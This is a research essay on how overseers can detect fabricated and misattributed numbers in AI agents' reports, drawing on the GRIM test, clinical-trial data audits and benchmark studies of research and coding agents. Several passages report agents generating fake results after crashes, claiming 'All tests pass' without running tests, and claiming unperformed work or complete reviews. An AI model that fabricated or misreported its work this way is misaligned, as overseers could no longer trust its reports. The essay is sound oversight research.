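Agents' records can break at least six kinds of constraint:

| Constraint | Example of a conflict | What must be true for it to count |
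|---|---|---|
| Uniqueness | Two reports cite job 4471, one for an image classifier and one for a translation model | Job numbers never restart, and each job trains one model |
| Agreement | The report gives 81.5% for seed 3 and the results file gives 78.1% | Both figures are for the same metric, test set and version of the model |
| Order in time | A report sent at 14:00 quotes the result of a job that started at 14:02 | Both clocks are right and use the same time zone |
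| Totals | A suite of 500 tests has 460 passes and 52 failures | Nobody counted a repeated test twice |
| Capacity | An agent reports six eight-hour runs in one day on one machine | The machine runs one job at a time |
| Excessive similarity | The training curves for seeds 2 and 3 match to the last decimal place | Changing the seed really changes the run |

The first five conflicts are impossible if the assumptions hold, but the assumptions fail quite easily. For example, if a harness logs a job at 14:02 in universal time and an agent in New York stamps its report 09:10 in local winter time, the report seems to come almost five hours before the job, when it actually came eight minutes after. Comparisons of results usually need some tolerance too, because training twice with the same seed on a graphics processor doesn't always give exactly the same accuracy. If one record gives 78.1% and the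 other gives 78.2%, the agent probably didn't lie.

Excessive similarity can occur in honest records. Two runs could in principle produce the same curve by chance, and a script that ignores its seed setting will produce the same curve every time. The overseer therefore has to estimate how often honest records match, which is the hard part.

Some constraints also take more data to check than others. The overseer can check the test totals from one report, but a violation of a capacity limit often shows up only when someone adds up many records that each look fine. The financier Bernard Madoff, for example, reported more options trading than the market could have handled.

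### The GRIM test

An arithmetic check can show that even a single reported number is impossible. In *The GRIM test* (short for granularity-related inconsistency of means), Brown and Heathers (2016) showed that some averages cannot come from whole numbers. In their example, 28 people answer a question on a scale from 1 to 7, and the article reports a mean of 5.19, which no set of 28 whole-number answers can produce.

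Each answer is a whole number, so the 28 answers must add up to a whole number. Rounded to two decimal places, a total of 145 gives a mean of 5.18, and the next possible total, 146, gives 5.21. The reported mean of 5.19 is therefore impossible, although nothing about it looks odd.

The same arithmetic works for accuracy, which is the number of correct answers divided by the number of test cases. If the classifier's test set has 420 images, 341 correct answers give 81.2% and 339 give 80.7%, so the figures for seeds 1 and 2 are possible. No number of correct answers gives the reported 81.5%, because 342 give 81.4% and 343 give 81.7%. An overseer could detect this fabrication without a trace, a log or a second report.

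Larger test sets weaken the check. With 420 images, 42% of percentages with one decimal place are possible. An agent that picks the last digits at random therefore has a 42% chance of passing with one invented figure and about a 7% chance with three. With 1,000 or more images, almost any figure passes, and many machine-learning test sets are larger than that.

Brown and Heathers tried the test on 260 articles from three psychology journals. Only 71 had suitable data and small enough samples, and 36 of those contained at least one mean that seemed impossible. They asked for the data behind the 21 most worrying articles and could check nine. All nine contained reporting errors with ordinary causes: wrong sample sizes, missing answers, numbers copied into the wrong place, and a spreadsheet formula that covered the wrong cells. In one article, the means that looked impossible were correct averages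 of several questions, and the real errors were elsewhere. The nine may not be typical, since an author who had made up the data would have good reason not to send it.

*Assumptions, Borderline Cases, and Misapplications of the GRIM Test in Forensic Metascience*, a commentary from July 2026, lists five things an overseer has to know before calling a mean impossible: that the data are whole numbers, that the mean is a direct average of them, that the sample size is right, the number of decimal places, and the rounding rule. One false alarm came from a debate about whether men can smell women's sexual arousal. A critic treated each participant's attractiveness score as one whole number. The researchers replied that each score combined two or three ratings, which allows finer averages, so some of the means that had seemed impossible were possible.

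For agents, the condition about sample size is probably the most likely to fail. Some evaluation scripts process images in batches and drop the last batch if it is incomplete. With batches of 32, such a script would score only 416 of the 420 images. An accuracy of 81.5%, which is impossible with 420 images, could then be genuine, because 339 correct answers out of 416 is 81.5%.

Whether a mean passes can even depend on the rounding rule. A trial with cancer patients reported means of 5.67 and 5.77 for two groups of 40. Totals of 227 and 231 would give exactly 5.675 and 5.775, which most people round up to 5.68 and 5.78, so the commentary counts both means as borderline failures. Brown and Heathers let exact halves round either way and would have passed both. The journal later retracted the trial after concerns about its data and p-values, so something may well have been wrong, but these two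 means alone are weak evidence of it.

### Checking the rows behind a summary

Inventing raw data is harder than inventing a summary, because hundreds of rows can break constraints in many more ways than a few numbers can. The best evidence of how much this matters comes from a medical journal.

John Carlisle, an anaesthetist and an editor of the journal *Anaesthesia*, examined all 526 randomised trials submitted to the journal between February 2017 and March 2020. For 153 of them, he also had a spreadsheet with a row for each patient. He sorted and plotted the columns, coloured repeated values, and looked for copied sequences, impossible values and wrong calculations. *False individual patient data and zombie randomised controlled trials submitted to Anaesthesia* (Carlisle, 2020) reports that 67 of the 153 trials with spreadsheets contained false data (44%), compared with 6 of the 373 without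 (2%). Carlisle considered 40 of the 153 fatally flawed, compared with 3 of the 373.

Some of this gap comes from how Carlisle chose the trials. Until March 2019, the journal asked for spreadsheets only when a trial already looked suspicious. It then began to request them routinely from the countries that submitted the most papers. Patient-level rows also seem to have made a large difference, because the share of all trials in which Carlisle found false data rose from 4% to 29% after routine requests began. The mix of countries that sent spreadsheets doesn't explain the whole rise, since the share among trials from mainland China alone rose from 4 of 47 to 23 of 49.

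The number of fabricated trials is much less certain. Carlisle judged the trials himself, and "false data" included honest mistakes. Nobody independently established which trials were genuine, so the study gives no false-positive rate. Carlisle also admits he was less inclined to trust authors who had submitted a bad trial before.

Summary statistics would have missed most of the cases. Carlisle tested whether the patient groups' average age, weight and so on differed by more, or by less, than expected from random allocation. Of the 73 trials with false data, 61 had a p-value above 0.01, the threshold below which the *New England Journal of Medicine* had chosen to investigate. One of the few trials that Carlisle judged untrustworthy without a spreadsheet reported 32 rates that all had even numerators, such as 26 out of 100 patients. If odd and even numbers were equally likely and the rates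 were independent, the chance of that would be one in 4.3 billion. But an innocent mistake could also cause it. If each group really had 50 patients and someone wrote the percentages down as counts, every numerator would be even.

Having the rows did not guarantee seeing the problem. Carlisle spent hours editing a paper before noticing, at its fourth revision, that sequences of numbers repeated in one group's columns. The authors explained that an uncredited medical student had made the data up. In a trial the journal had already published, Carlisle saw the copied segments only after sorting the 536 rows by age, height and weight.

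Three other trials, all by the same authors, are closer to what an overseer of agents would look for. Their spreadsheets shared some participants, with details such as age or weight changed. Carlisle noticed this only when reviewing the three spreadsheets together. Someone who compared each paper only with its own data could not have found it.

An overseer could likewise ask an agent for its prediction on each of the 420 images, not just the accuracy. This would make some results harder to fabricate, but seeing the rows could help much less with agents than with people. People who fake rows by hand tend to copy and paste, while an agent can write a short script that generates new rows with realistic noise.

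### How many matches to expect by chance

Repeated rows are suspicious in one spreadsheet, but in a large enough collection some honest records will match too. Calculating how many is simple. Each of n records can form a pair with n − 1 others, and multiplying the two numbers counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs. If each pair has a probability p of matching by chance, the expected number of matching pairs is

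n(n − 1)/2 × p.

This is correct even if the pairs are not independent, because expected values add up regardless.

If an overseer compares 10,000 honest records, and any two have a one-in-a-million chance of matching, the overseer should expect about 50 matches among the 49,995,000 pairs. An overseer who dismissed that chance as negligible and treated every match as fabrication would make about 50 false accusations. If the pairs are roughly independent, the number of matches will also typically vary by about seven from one collection to another, so ten fabricated pairs could easily go unnoticed among the honest ones. To keep the chance of any coincidental match to about 5%, the overseer would need a type of match specific enough that two honest records have only a one-in-a-billion chance of producing it.

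A match is stronger evidence when the overseer already suspects one particular record, because comparing it with the other 9,999 gives only 0.01 expected matches by chance. Three or more identical records are also stronger evidence than a pair. If all values are equally likely, the expected number of chance triplets among the 10,000 records is only about 0.17.

In 2001, forensic scientists in Arizona reported that two apparently unrelated men in their DNA database matched at nine of the thirteen places on the genome that the profile covered. They estimated that one in 754 million white Americans would have that nine-place profile. The database held 65,493 profiles. Weir (2007) pointed out in *The Rarity of DNA Profiles* that these make over two billion pairs. If each pair has a one in 754 million chance of matching, the chance of at least one match is about 94%.

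Andersen, Curran and Tvedebrink (2025) explain in *Empirical testing of DNA match probabilities* that this probability is too low for the purpose. It is the chance that somebody has the particular profile these two men shared, but the search would have turned up any two men who matched at any nine places, which is far more likely. The whole database had 122 pairs that matched at nine places, 20 at ten, and one each at eleven and twelve, according to DNA-VIEW's *Arizona DNA Database Matches*. Weir's model, with a deliberately generous allowance for shared ancestry, predicts about 540 pairs at nine places and 20 at ten. An overseer could make the same mistake by noticing that two training curves agree from step 12 to step 20 and calculating the chance of agreement over just that stretch, when agreement over any other stretch would have looked equally suspicious.

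Kinship affects the probability of a match even more. By Weir's figures, two unrelated people match at all thirteen places with a probability of about 2 in 100 trillion, and full siblings with a probability of about 5 in a million, which is 250 million times higher. Many agents' records are related too. Runs may share a script, a dataset and default settings, and two agents that ask the same tool the same question should get the same answer. Copies of one model might also invent the same non-existent citation without any contact between them. If an overseer calculates p as though the records were independent, the result may be wrong by many orders of magnitude.

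### The dispute over near-duplicate interviews

Survey researchers argued publicly about this problem. Interviewers who want to avoid work, or firms short of respondents, sometimes copy a real interview and change a few answers. In *Don't Get Duped*, Kuriakose and Robbins (2015) proposed a way to find such copies. For each respondent, their program finds the other respondent with the most similar answers and records the share of questions on which the two agree. If more than 5% of respondents in a survey agree with someone else on over 85% of the questions, the method flags the survey as probably containing falsified data.

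The 85% threshold came partly from simulations. Kuriakose and Robbins generated 100,000 artificial surveys, each with 1,000 respondents and 100 yes-or-no questions. On average, respondents agreed with their closest match on 66% of the questions, and none reached 85%. In two well-regarded, long-running American surveys, fewer than 0.05% of respondents were above the threshold. Kuriakose and Robbins then applied the test to a collection that *Can you trust international surveys* (2016) describes as 1,008 national surveys with more than 1.2 million observations, and nearly one in five of the surveys failed.

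Simmons, Mercer and colleagues at the Pew Research Center, whose own surveys were in the collection, replied in *Evaluating a New Proposal for Detecting Data Falsification in Surveys* (2016) that genuine surveys also fail the test. They first objected to the simulations, which seem to have made "yes" and "no" equally likely for every question. Real questions often have a majority answer, which makes respondents agree far more. When they let the share of "yes" answers vary at random between questions, the typical simulated survey had 15% of respondents above the threshold with 60 questions and 91% with 20.

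They also found a mistake in Kuriakose and Robbins's argument that close matches are rare. The argument relied on the fact that two people who have a 95% chance of agreeing on each of 100 questions will agree on all of them less than 1% of the time. But the same two people will agree on at least 85 questions over 99% of the time.

The most persuasive part of the reply used real interviews. Simmons and colleagues applied the threshold to four American political surveys in which they had little reason to suspect fraud, since the interviews were conducted by telephone with supervisors listening in. All four surveys failed, with between 12% and 39% of respondents above the threshold. In a large survey about religion, 39% of Mormons and 1% of Jews were above the threshold on the same 41 questions, because Mormons agree with one another more about religion.

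Robbins answered in Good Authority's *Yes, you can trust international surveys. Mostly* (2016) that 85% was "not a magic number" and that the test only flags surveys for further investigation. Robbins accepted that the American religion survey was a false alarm, but the program had also found a small set of fabricated interviews in the Arab Barometer, a survey project that Robbins directs, and had led another project to discover that it had published the wrong data file.

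Pew has the stronger argument about the threshold, because a cut-off that flags four out of four carefully monitored surveys can't support the claim that a fifth of international surveys contain fraud. But Pew's reply doesn't show that the flagged surveys were free of fraud, and similarity may still be useful as one sign among several.

A later study supports that more modest use. Cohen and Warner (2021), in *How to get better survey data more efficiently*, studied 13,253 interviews from nine countries in Latin America and the Caribbean, including 933 that the organisers had cancelled for low quality. They trained statistical models to predict the cancellations from 141 checks. The share of questions answered ranked first, followed by two checks much like the capacity constraint: whether a neighbourhood had more than ten interviews when the plan called for six, and how long the interview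 took. The similarity measure ranked ninth. Thirty checks together did about as well as all 141. However, a cancelled interview was not proven to be fabricated, and the staff who cancelled interviews had seen some of the same checks.

An overseer who controls the agent's harness can run the same script many times with different seeds, count the matches, and use the counts to set the threshold. Pollsters can't repeat a national survey a hundred times to see how often honest answers coincide. The overseer's threshold would apply only to that kind of task, just as a threshold from one survey doesn't suit another.

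### Software that reads many transcripts

Developers and testers already use software to examine agents' traces in bulk. The UK AI Security Institute analysed almost 6,400 traces from its testing exercises, largely because a pass rate shows how often agents fail but not why. For example, an agent may have refused a task it could have done. Docent, a tool described in Transluce's *Analyzing long agent transcripts (Docent)*, helps people find corrupted tasks, faults in the harness and unexpected behaviour in traces that can each run to hundreds of thousands of tokens (words or pieces of words).

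These systems could presumably help find fabrications, but nobody appears to have published a test of how many fabricated tool outputs one catches by linking values across traces. The evidence that comparing many records exposes fabrication therefore still concerns fabrication by people.

### Fabrications that leave no conflict

Some fabrications break no constraint, such as a single plausible value that nobody else recorded. If an agent invents a bank balance after a failed call, as in the experiment by Sethi and colleagues, no other record contradicts it unless someone else looks up the same account. The number is also unlikely to look strange, since the agents in Gurram's study that made no call usually stated the result they had expected.

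Natural variation between runs hides other invented results. If real runs of the classifier score between 80% and 82% depending on the seed, an invented 81.5% falls within that range. Repeating the run exposes the invention only if the true value is far enough from it, such as 78.1%. If the true value were 81.4%, the overseer would have no grounds for complaint, even though the agent never ran anything.

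An agent can also invent the rows first and calculate the summary from them. The totals then add up and the mean passes the GRIM test, because the agent did real arithmetic on invented data.

Agreement between agents can also be misleading. Two agents that read the same truncated sales table, like the one in the experiment by Kaynar and colleagues, would report the same wrong revenue. An overseer might take the second report as confirmation of the first, and then suspect a third agent that had read the whole table.

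All this limits a check's recall. If a second record exists for 30% of the fabricated values, and comparison exposes 80% of those, the check finds 24% of the fabrications, however good the matcher is. Coverage of fabricated values may be lower than the average over all values, because agents probably fabricate most often when data are hard to get, and other agents are least likely to have recorded those data.

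An overseer can create more overlap by repeating some tool calls at random. If the overseer repeats 5% of them, and repeating a call always exposes an invented value, a report with 20 invented values has a 64% chance of being caught. A report with one invented value among many real ones still has a 95% chance of going undetected.

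## Invented numbers and misattributed numbers

The third premise, that a conflict indicates fabrication and not honest error, holds only if most of the unsupported numbers in agents' reports are invented and few are real values in the wrong place. If the report gives 80.7% for seed 3 and the results file gives 78.1%, the conflict may be only a misattribution, because 80.7% is seed 2's accuracy. Papers by research agents are a good place to count invented and misattributed numbers, because they contain many numbers and a few benchmarks publish the files behind them.

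### Two benchmarks that made fabrication look dominant

In *MLR-Bench*, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested agents on open-ended machine-learning research. The benchmark has 201 tasks, but they ran experiments for only ten, using the coding agent Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet. A language-model judge with access to the code flagged eight of the ten for reporting results that came from synthetic or placeholder data. Later papers cite this as a finding that agents produce fabricated or invalid results about 80% of the time.

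Fabrication often began when the code crashed or a software package was missing. Instead of reporting the failure, the agent generated results that looked right, even when its instructions told it not to. One human reviewer became suspicious because the paper reported a score of 0.65 for a random sampling method that should have scored about 0.5. Chen and colleagues also examined ten papers from each of two research systems, using language models to look for problems and human annotators to check what the models found. More than half of each system's papers contained faked results. Fabrication was common in these experiments, but the 80% figure comes from ten tasks and one model from early 2025.

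A larger benchmark with newer models seemed to confirm these findings. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents 15 open problems proposed by scientists, mostly from US national laboratories. Each agent wrote a paper on each problem and handed in its code and logs. GPT-6 Astra, acting as judge, answered a list of integrity questions about each paper, such as whether its numbers matched the logs. Only 21 of the 135 papers passed: 11 by GPT-6 Astra, six by GPT-5.6 Sol and four by Claude Opus 5.5.

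A paper failed if it fell short on a single question, so the other 114 were not necessarily fraudulent. With a pass mark of 90%, 31 papers would have passed. The judge found a mismatch between paper and code in 90 papers, numbers that contradicted the evidence in 85, and claims of work that the agent had not done in 68. Some papers could have several of these faults. It found only two papers that presented hard-coded results as computed.

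In one case that Lee and colleagues describe, a false claim arose without anyone inventing a result. Claude Fable 5 planned to test four variants of a method at two settings each, but its launch script included them at only one setting, so four runs never took place. The agent then wrote a program to check that all the runs had finished. That program took its list of runs from the launch script, so both records omitted the same four runs and the program reported 41 out of 41 complete.

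### Where the unsupported numbers came from

Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) asked in *Beyond fabrication* whether the numbers in these papers were invented or misplaced. They first broke down the judge's verdicts by question. Papers failed 52% of the questions about whether they matched the code and 38% of those about whether their numbers could be traced, but only 1% of those about hard-coded values. A typical mismatch was a reported 400 passes through the training data when the logs recorded 320, or ten reported seeds when the agent had run nine.

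They then labelled 256 numbers from 18 of the submissions by hand. Forty-five were settings or extraction errors. Of the other 211, 158 were "traceable", meaning that a result file gave that value for the quantity described in the paper. Another 47 were "wrong source", meaning that the value occurred only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic. The remaining six were "not found", meaning that nothing in the files supported them.

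So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, existed somewhere in the agent's files. The sample contained too many numbers of the kind that is easy to verify, and after Alfaqeeh and colleagues corrected for this the share was 81%. Their examples include:

| What the paper reported | Where the value occurred |
|---|---|
| An error of 0.045 for the proposed method | The standard deviation of a different run |
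| A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | The baseline method's fidelity |
| An average error over three seeds | The error for one seed |
| An error of 0.144 for a control condition | The error for a different condition |
| A 1.57-fold increase in quantum gates | A log line saying that a step took 1.57 seconds |

Some of the six numbers without a source were quoted from earlier literature, and others looked like quantities the agent had worked out while writing and never saved. Nobody could conclude from the files alone that any of the six was fabricated.

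### Why it is not enough to find the number

The obvious automatic test searches the agent's files for each reported number, much as the monitor in Gurram's study searched the tool outputs. On these papers, between 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers passed the test. Misattributed numbers always pass because they are in the files.

An invented number usually passes too. Alfaqeeh and colleagues changed the last digits of reported numbers to make decoys that were wrong by construction, and 88% of the decoys matched a value in the working directory. Chance matches are again the problem, because each reported number is compared against every number in the directory. A directory can contain thousands of values, and a number with two or three digits will often match one of them.

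The 88% match rate for decoys also weakens the main finding. If agents had made up all 53 unsupported numbers, and made-up numbers matched as often as decoys do, about 47 of them would have turned up in the files anyway, and 47 did. We can't tell misattribution from invention by the count alone, so the case for misattribution depends on where the values turned up. A baseline's fidelity reported under the proposed method's name looks like a mix-up, but a gate count that matches a timer looks more like a coincidence, so the agent may have invented it. Alfaqeeh and colleagues write that only a few of the matches were with unrelated lines like this, but they don't give a count for each pattern. Misattribution is probably the more common fault in these papers, though the 81% is better read as an upper limit than as an estimate.

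Because they took the result files as the truth, their labels would also miss one kind of fabrication. An agent whose experiment crashes can write a script that generates a fake results file, as in the cases that Chen and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues describe. Every number copied from that file would count as traceable. The judge found few hard-coded results in this benchmark, so the problem may have been small.

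### Checking the context as well as the value

To catch misattribution, a program has to test whether a number belongs to the result the paper describes. Alfaqeeh and colleagues built a checker that does this with fixed rules and no language model.

It first extracts the paper's numbers, leaving out whole numbers, which are mostly counts and years, and numbers with only one significant digit. It then indexes the result files, such as logs and tables. It ignores the code, the agent's notes and the paper itself, because a number in the agent's own prose doesn't show that an experiment produced it. (An early version indexed text copies of the paper by mistake, so a paper could serve as evidence for itself.)

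The next step is the value match, which finds entries in a result file that round to the reported number. One paper reported a half-chain entropy, a quantity from quantum physics, of 0.8749 bits. Two entries matched, one of which was 0.87487. Another paper reported a result of 0.1000 for an encoder, and 24 entries matched.

The checker then scores the context of each match. Let C be the set of words around the number in the paper, and E the set of words in the entry's label and file path. The score is

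|C ∩ E| / (√|C ∪ E| × √|C|),

which is the number of shared words, scaled down when either context is long. The entry 0.87487 had the label "half_chain_entropy_bits", which shares several words with the sentence in the paper, and it scored 0.38. The best match for 0.1000 was a configuration setting, which scored 0.11. The threshold is 0.12.

A high score can still be a coincidence if a file holds many similar numbers with similar labels. The checker therefore repeats the search with ten decoys, which differ from the reported number by 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 units in the last decimal place, up and down. For 0.8749 they run from 0.8739 to 0.8759. If d of the ten decoys score at least as high as the real number, the checker calculates

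p = (1 + d)/11

and requires p to be at most 0.1. Since 1/11 is 0.09 and 2/11 is 0.18, the real number has to beat every decoy.

The checker marks a number "certified" if it passes both tests, "unattributed" if an entry matches its value but a test fails, and "untraced" if no entry matches its value. It certified 0.8749 and marked 0.1000 unattributed. Both verdicts were consistent with the human labels, which classed 0.8749 as traceable and 0.1000 as coming from the wrong source.

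The context score mainly catches real values in the wrong place, and the decoy test would matter most if an agent had invented the number. Among the numbers that passed the value match, 77% were traceable. Requiring a good context score raised this to 92%. Adding the decoy test did not raise it further, but it reduced the share of decoys that the checker would certify from 18.9% to 1.3%.

The context score is unreliable when two results have nearly the same description. Suppose the paper's words are "seed", "3", "test" and "accuracy", and the entry's are "seed", "2", "test" and "accuracy". Three of the four words in each description match, so the score is 3/(√4 × √4), or 0.75, far above the threshold. If the results file contains only the three true accuracies (81.2%, 80.7% and 78.1%), no decoy matches anything, and the checker certifies seed 2's 80.7% as the result for seed 3. An overseer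 who wants to catch such mistakes should require the seed numbers to match exactly instead of scoring them like any other words.

### Certified, uncertified and false

The checker certified 85 of the 211 labelled numbers, and 78 of those were traceable, a precision of 92% (95% confidence interval 84% to 97%). On papers that Alfaqeeh and colleagues had set aside until the rules were final, 27 of 29 certified numbers were traceable.

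Its recall is much lower. After weighting, it certified 34% of the traceable numbers in the held-out papers and 39% in a test half of the remaining papers. Some correct matches fell just below the threshold because a sentence that reports several numbers contains many words unrelated to any one of them. In other cases, a log line or an entry with a generic label scored higher than the true source.

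Most numbers that the checker does not certify are still traceable (57% in the papers set aside and 72% in the others). An overseer who treated uncertified numbers as false would usually be wrong, and would be wrong even more often if they treated them as invented, because most of the unsupported numbers also matched something in the files.

The researchers also gave a language model, Claude Opus 5.5, the same labelling guide and evidence that the human annotators had. On the 129 numbers that had played no part in tuning any method, of which 94 were traceable, the results were:

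| Method | Numbers accepted | Of these, traceable | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| The value appears anywhere | 127 | 94 (74%) | 100% |
| Checker | 57 | 51 (89%) | 54% |
| Language model | 102 | 91 (89%) | 97% |
| Checker and language model agree | 52 | 51 (98%) | 54% |

(The checker's recall is higher here than the 34% and 39% above because this table does not correct for the easy numbers in the sample.)

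The language model finds nearly all the traceable numbers, more than the checker does at the same precision. But over all 211 numbers, it accepted 19 of the 53 unsupported ones, compared with seven for the checker. All 19 were misattributions, and it accepted none of the six numbers without a source, so real values with plausible labels misled it. The two methods work best together. An overseer could accept the numbers that the checker certifies, use the language model to sort the rest, and have a person look at any that still seem doubtful.

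Alfaqeeh and colleagues also ran the checker on 99 of the 135 submissions. On average, it certified 76% of the numbers in GPT-6 Astra's papers and 63% in GPT-5.6 Sol's, but only between 8% and 17% for each of the other seven agents. The researchers attribute the gap to how traceable the numbers are, because the checker's recall on labelled numbers was the same for GPT-5.6 Sol as for the other agents combined. But traceability can't explain the whole gap, because if the checker certifies 76% of GPT-6 Astra's numbers and 92% of its certifications are right, it must find at least 70% of that agent's traceable numbers, about twice its usual recall. GPT-6 Astra's files are presumably also easier to match, perhaps because their labels are clearer.

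GPT-6 Astra rated Claude Opus 5.5's papers almost as highly as GPT-5.6 Sol's, yet the checker certified only 14% of the numbers in Claude Opus 5.5's papers. GPT-6 Astra had only two or three questions about number traceability per paper, so it probably looked at headline results, which Claude Opus 5.5 mostly got right. When Claude Opus 5.5 regraded 30 of the papers, it passed 12 on integrity, while GPT-6 Astra had passed six of the same 30. The figure of "21 of 135" therefore depends on the judge as well as on the agents, and nobody has established which judge was more accurate.

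These results all come from one benchmark with 15 problems in computational science, and the split between "wrong source" and "not found" is based on 53 numbers. Both annotators belonged to the research team. They agreed on 94% of the 48 numbers that both labelled, but only after one of them had revised four labels to fit the written rules. When the same annotator relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the first labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". The study also leaves out whole numbers, so it doesn't count a paper that claims ten seeds when the agent ran nine.

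Even so, the third premise is too strong. A conflict shows that a reported number lacks support, but before calling it a fabrication, the overseer should search for the value elsewhere in the files and check whether it belongs to something the agent could easily have confused with the right result. Misattributed and invented numbers also need different remedies. Alfaqeeh and colleagues suggest that agents insert values into their papers directly from the result files instead of retyping them. This would prevent most of the misattributions they found, but it wouldn't stop an agent from inventing results for an experiment that never ran.

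### What auditors gain from logs and code

An overseer needs access to the files to look for the true source of a number. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) give an example of why this matters in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, a study of two automated research systems. They gave the systems a classification task with 20% or 30% of the test labels secretly flipped, so an honest accuracy could not be far above 80% or 70%, respectively. One system, The AI Scientist v2, reported 100% accuracy in three of its 20 runs.

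The 100% accuracy came from a real run, but on different data. The system had sometimes used only part of the dataset or created a new one, and its papers did not always mention this. An overseer who knew that the flipped labels made 100% impossible on the original dataset might wrongly conclude that the system had invented the figure or trained on the test data.

Luo and colleagues then measured how much the logs and code help an auditor. They collected 200 research projects for each of four faults: choosing easy benchmarks, letting test data into training, choosing flattering metrics, and reporting only the best of many results. Half of the projects in each set had the fault. A language model given only the paper was right 51.4% of the time, close to chance. Given the logs and code as well, it was right 74.0% of the time. The share of faults it found rose from 47.0% to 78.3%, and the share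 of sound projects it wrongly flagged fell from 44.3% to 30.0%. Accuracy improved most for test data in training, from 45.5% to 80.0%.

None of the four faults is fabrication, so these figures measure the value of access, not how often an auditor would catch an invented number. Luo and colleagues also inserted some faults by hand and edited the logs to match, which may have made those faults easier or harder to find than natural ones.

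A newer experiment tested false numbers directly. In *DiscoveryAgent*, Queen, Ciucă and colleagues (2026) describe a research system that saves a trace of its queries, results and code in organised checkpoints. They took 50 claims from one of its reports, altered 25 to make the results look better, and asked an audit agent to find the altered ones. They repeated the test with five different selections of claims. An auditor based on GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 of 0.965 with the trace and 0.268 with only the report. Flagging every claim would have scored 0.67, so the auditor without the trace must have missed most of the altered claims.

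Auditors did less well on traces from two other research systems. In one case, Queen and colleagues had raised a figure for data coverage from 44.3% to 58.7%. Only three of six auditors noticed, because the relevant summary pointed to another file instead of giving the true figure. In another case, auditors found inflated scores in only seven of nine attempts, because the trace mixed scores from different versions of a model. A trace like that would also make it easy for an agent to misattribute a score.

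Human reviewers also found more errors when they could question an audit agent. Eight reviewers had an hour each to find errors that the researchers had inserted into a paper. The four who had only the paper and code found an average of 0.25 inserted errors, and the four who could also question the agent found 3.50. The groups are very small, but the difference is large. Of the 33 problems that the second group reported, 14 matched an inserted error. The other 19 could be false alarms or real errors that the researchers had not inserted.

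This test is easier than real auditing in two ways. Half of the claims were false, a far higher share than an overseer should normally expect. The researchers also altered the claims after the work was finished, so the auditor could still find the true value in the trace. That isn't possible when an agent invents a result because a run failed.

Outside such experiments, overseers often lack the files. In *Autonomous Research Agents*, Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026) surveyed 24 automated research systems that others could run. Developers had released the code for 83% of the systems, but had released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run for only 38%. An overseer can learn from the code what a system could have done, but needs the trace to find out which run produced a number.

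### What coding agents leave out of their reports

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich (2026), in *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author*, compared coding agents' closing messages with logs of what the agents did, in 5,851 sessions from real software projects with 355,942 tool calls. On average, a closing message referred to about one action in eleven. Leaving actions out is reasonable in a summary, since a typical session had 59 of them. But a language model given only the closing message could reconstruct just a fifth of the log, even though it had to name only the type of each action, such as reading or editing a file.

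This often leaves an overseer with little to compare. The typical report contained four claims, and about a third of all claims were about outcomes ("the bug is fixed") rather than actions. A log of actions can confirm an outcome only if one of the actions tested it.

Many agents had also stated a plan before they began. When an agent followed its plan, its report resembled the log, but the further it departed from the plan, the more its report resembled the plan instead. An agent that planned to edit a file, run the tests and push the changes, but stopped after the edit, might therefore report all three. Its report would conflict with the log even if it contained no invented or misattributed numbers. However, Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich could compare only the order and types of actions, and they do not claim that these reports were wrong about outcomes.

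One agent reported "All tests pass", but the log showed that it had only searched the text of the test files and never run a test. Another reported that it had created a pull request (a proposed change to a project's code), but the log contained no command that would create one. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich hesitate to call such claims fabrications, because the agent may have believed them. The definition used here doesn't depend on belief, so "All tests pass" is a fabrication if no tool returned that result.

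They could not reliably measure how common such claims are. They used a language model to judge the claims that simple rules couldn't match to an action, then checked 99 of its verdicts by hand. The model had accepted 67% of these claims, while the human coder accepted 36%. They therefore drew no conclusions from the model's estimate that 35.3% of all claims were unsupported. Like the language model that accepted 19 misattributed numbers, this one accepted too many claims, so the true rate is probably higher.

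False claims to have reviewed every file are much easier to check. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026), agents had to review a set of files, and in 67.9% of runs they left at least one required file completely unread. Depending on the model, 59% to 96% of these incomplete runs ended in a misleading report that either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. An overseer with the trace can find the gap by comparing the required files with those the agent opened. A mix-up between two values can't explain an unopened file, so the mismatch is good evidence that a claim to have reviewed everything is false.

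The trace is less helpful when the agent acted but the action didn't work. *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026) describes a user who reported errors about missing database tables. The agent said it had fixed the database setup, but the routine meant to create the tables discarded every command it received. The log would show an edit to the right part of the program, which seems to support the agent's claim. The overseer would have to read the code or run it to discover that the claim was false.

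## Citations to works that do not exist

Citations are easier to check than an invented bank balance, which may contradict nothing because nobody else recorded it. An overseer can look up a cited work in the public catalogues that publishers, libraries and search services keep. Citations therefore test the first three premises in practice, on a very large scale: that the overseer can link each reference to the right catalogue entry, that an invented work will be missing from the catalogue or contradict it, and that such a failure means someone made the reference up. References have a standard form and the catalogues are huge, so any problem that arises here is likely to be worse for agents' logs and measurements.

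Nearly all the evidence concerns published papers and preprints (papers posted online before peer review), not agents' reports. A false reference may come from a chatbot, but a person may also have mistyped it or copied it from another bibliography, and the citation itself rarely shows which. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) provides the nearest evidence on agents. It reports that even systems with web search fabricated between 3% and 13% of the web addresses they cited. To tell invented addresses from dead ones, the researchers checked the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. An archived copy shows that a page once existed, but a page with no copy may also have existed, because the archive may never have saved it.

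### Two audits with very different totals

Two teams published audits of about 2.5 million papers each in 2026. In *Fabricated citations*, published in *The Lancet*, Topaz and colleagues found 4,046 fabricated references in 2,810 biomedical papers from just over three years. *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, by Zhao, Wang and colleagues, estimated that four large collections of papers gained 146,932 fabricated references in 2025.

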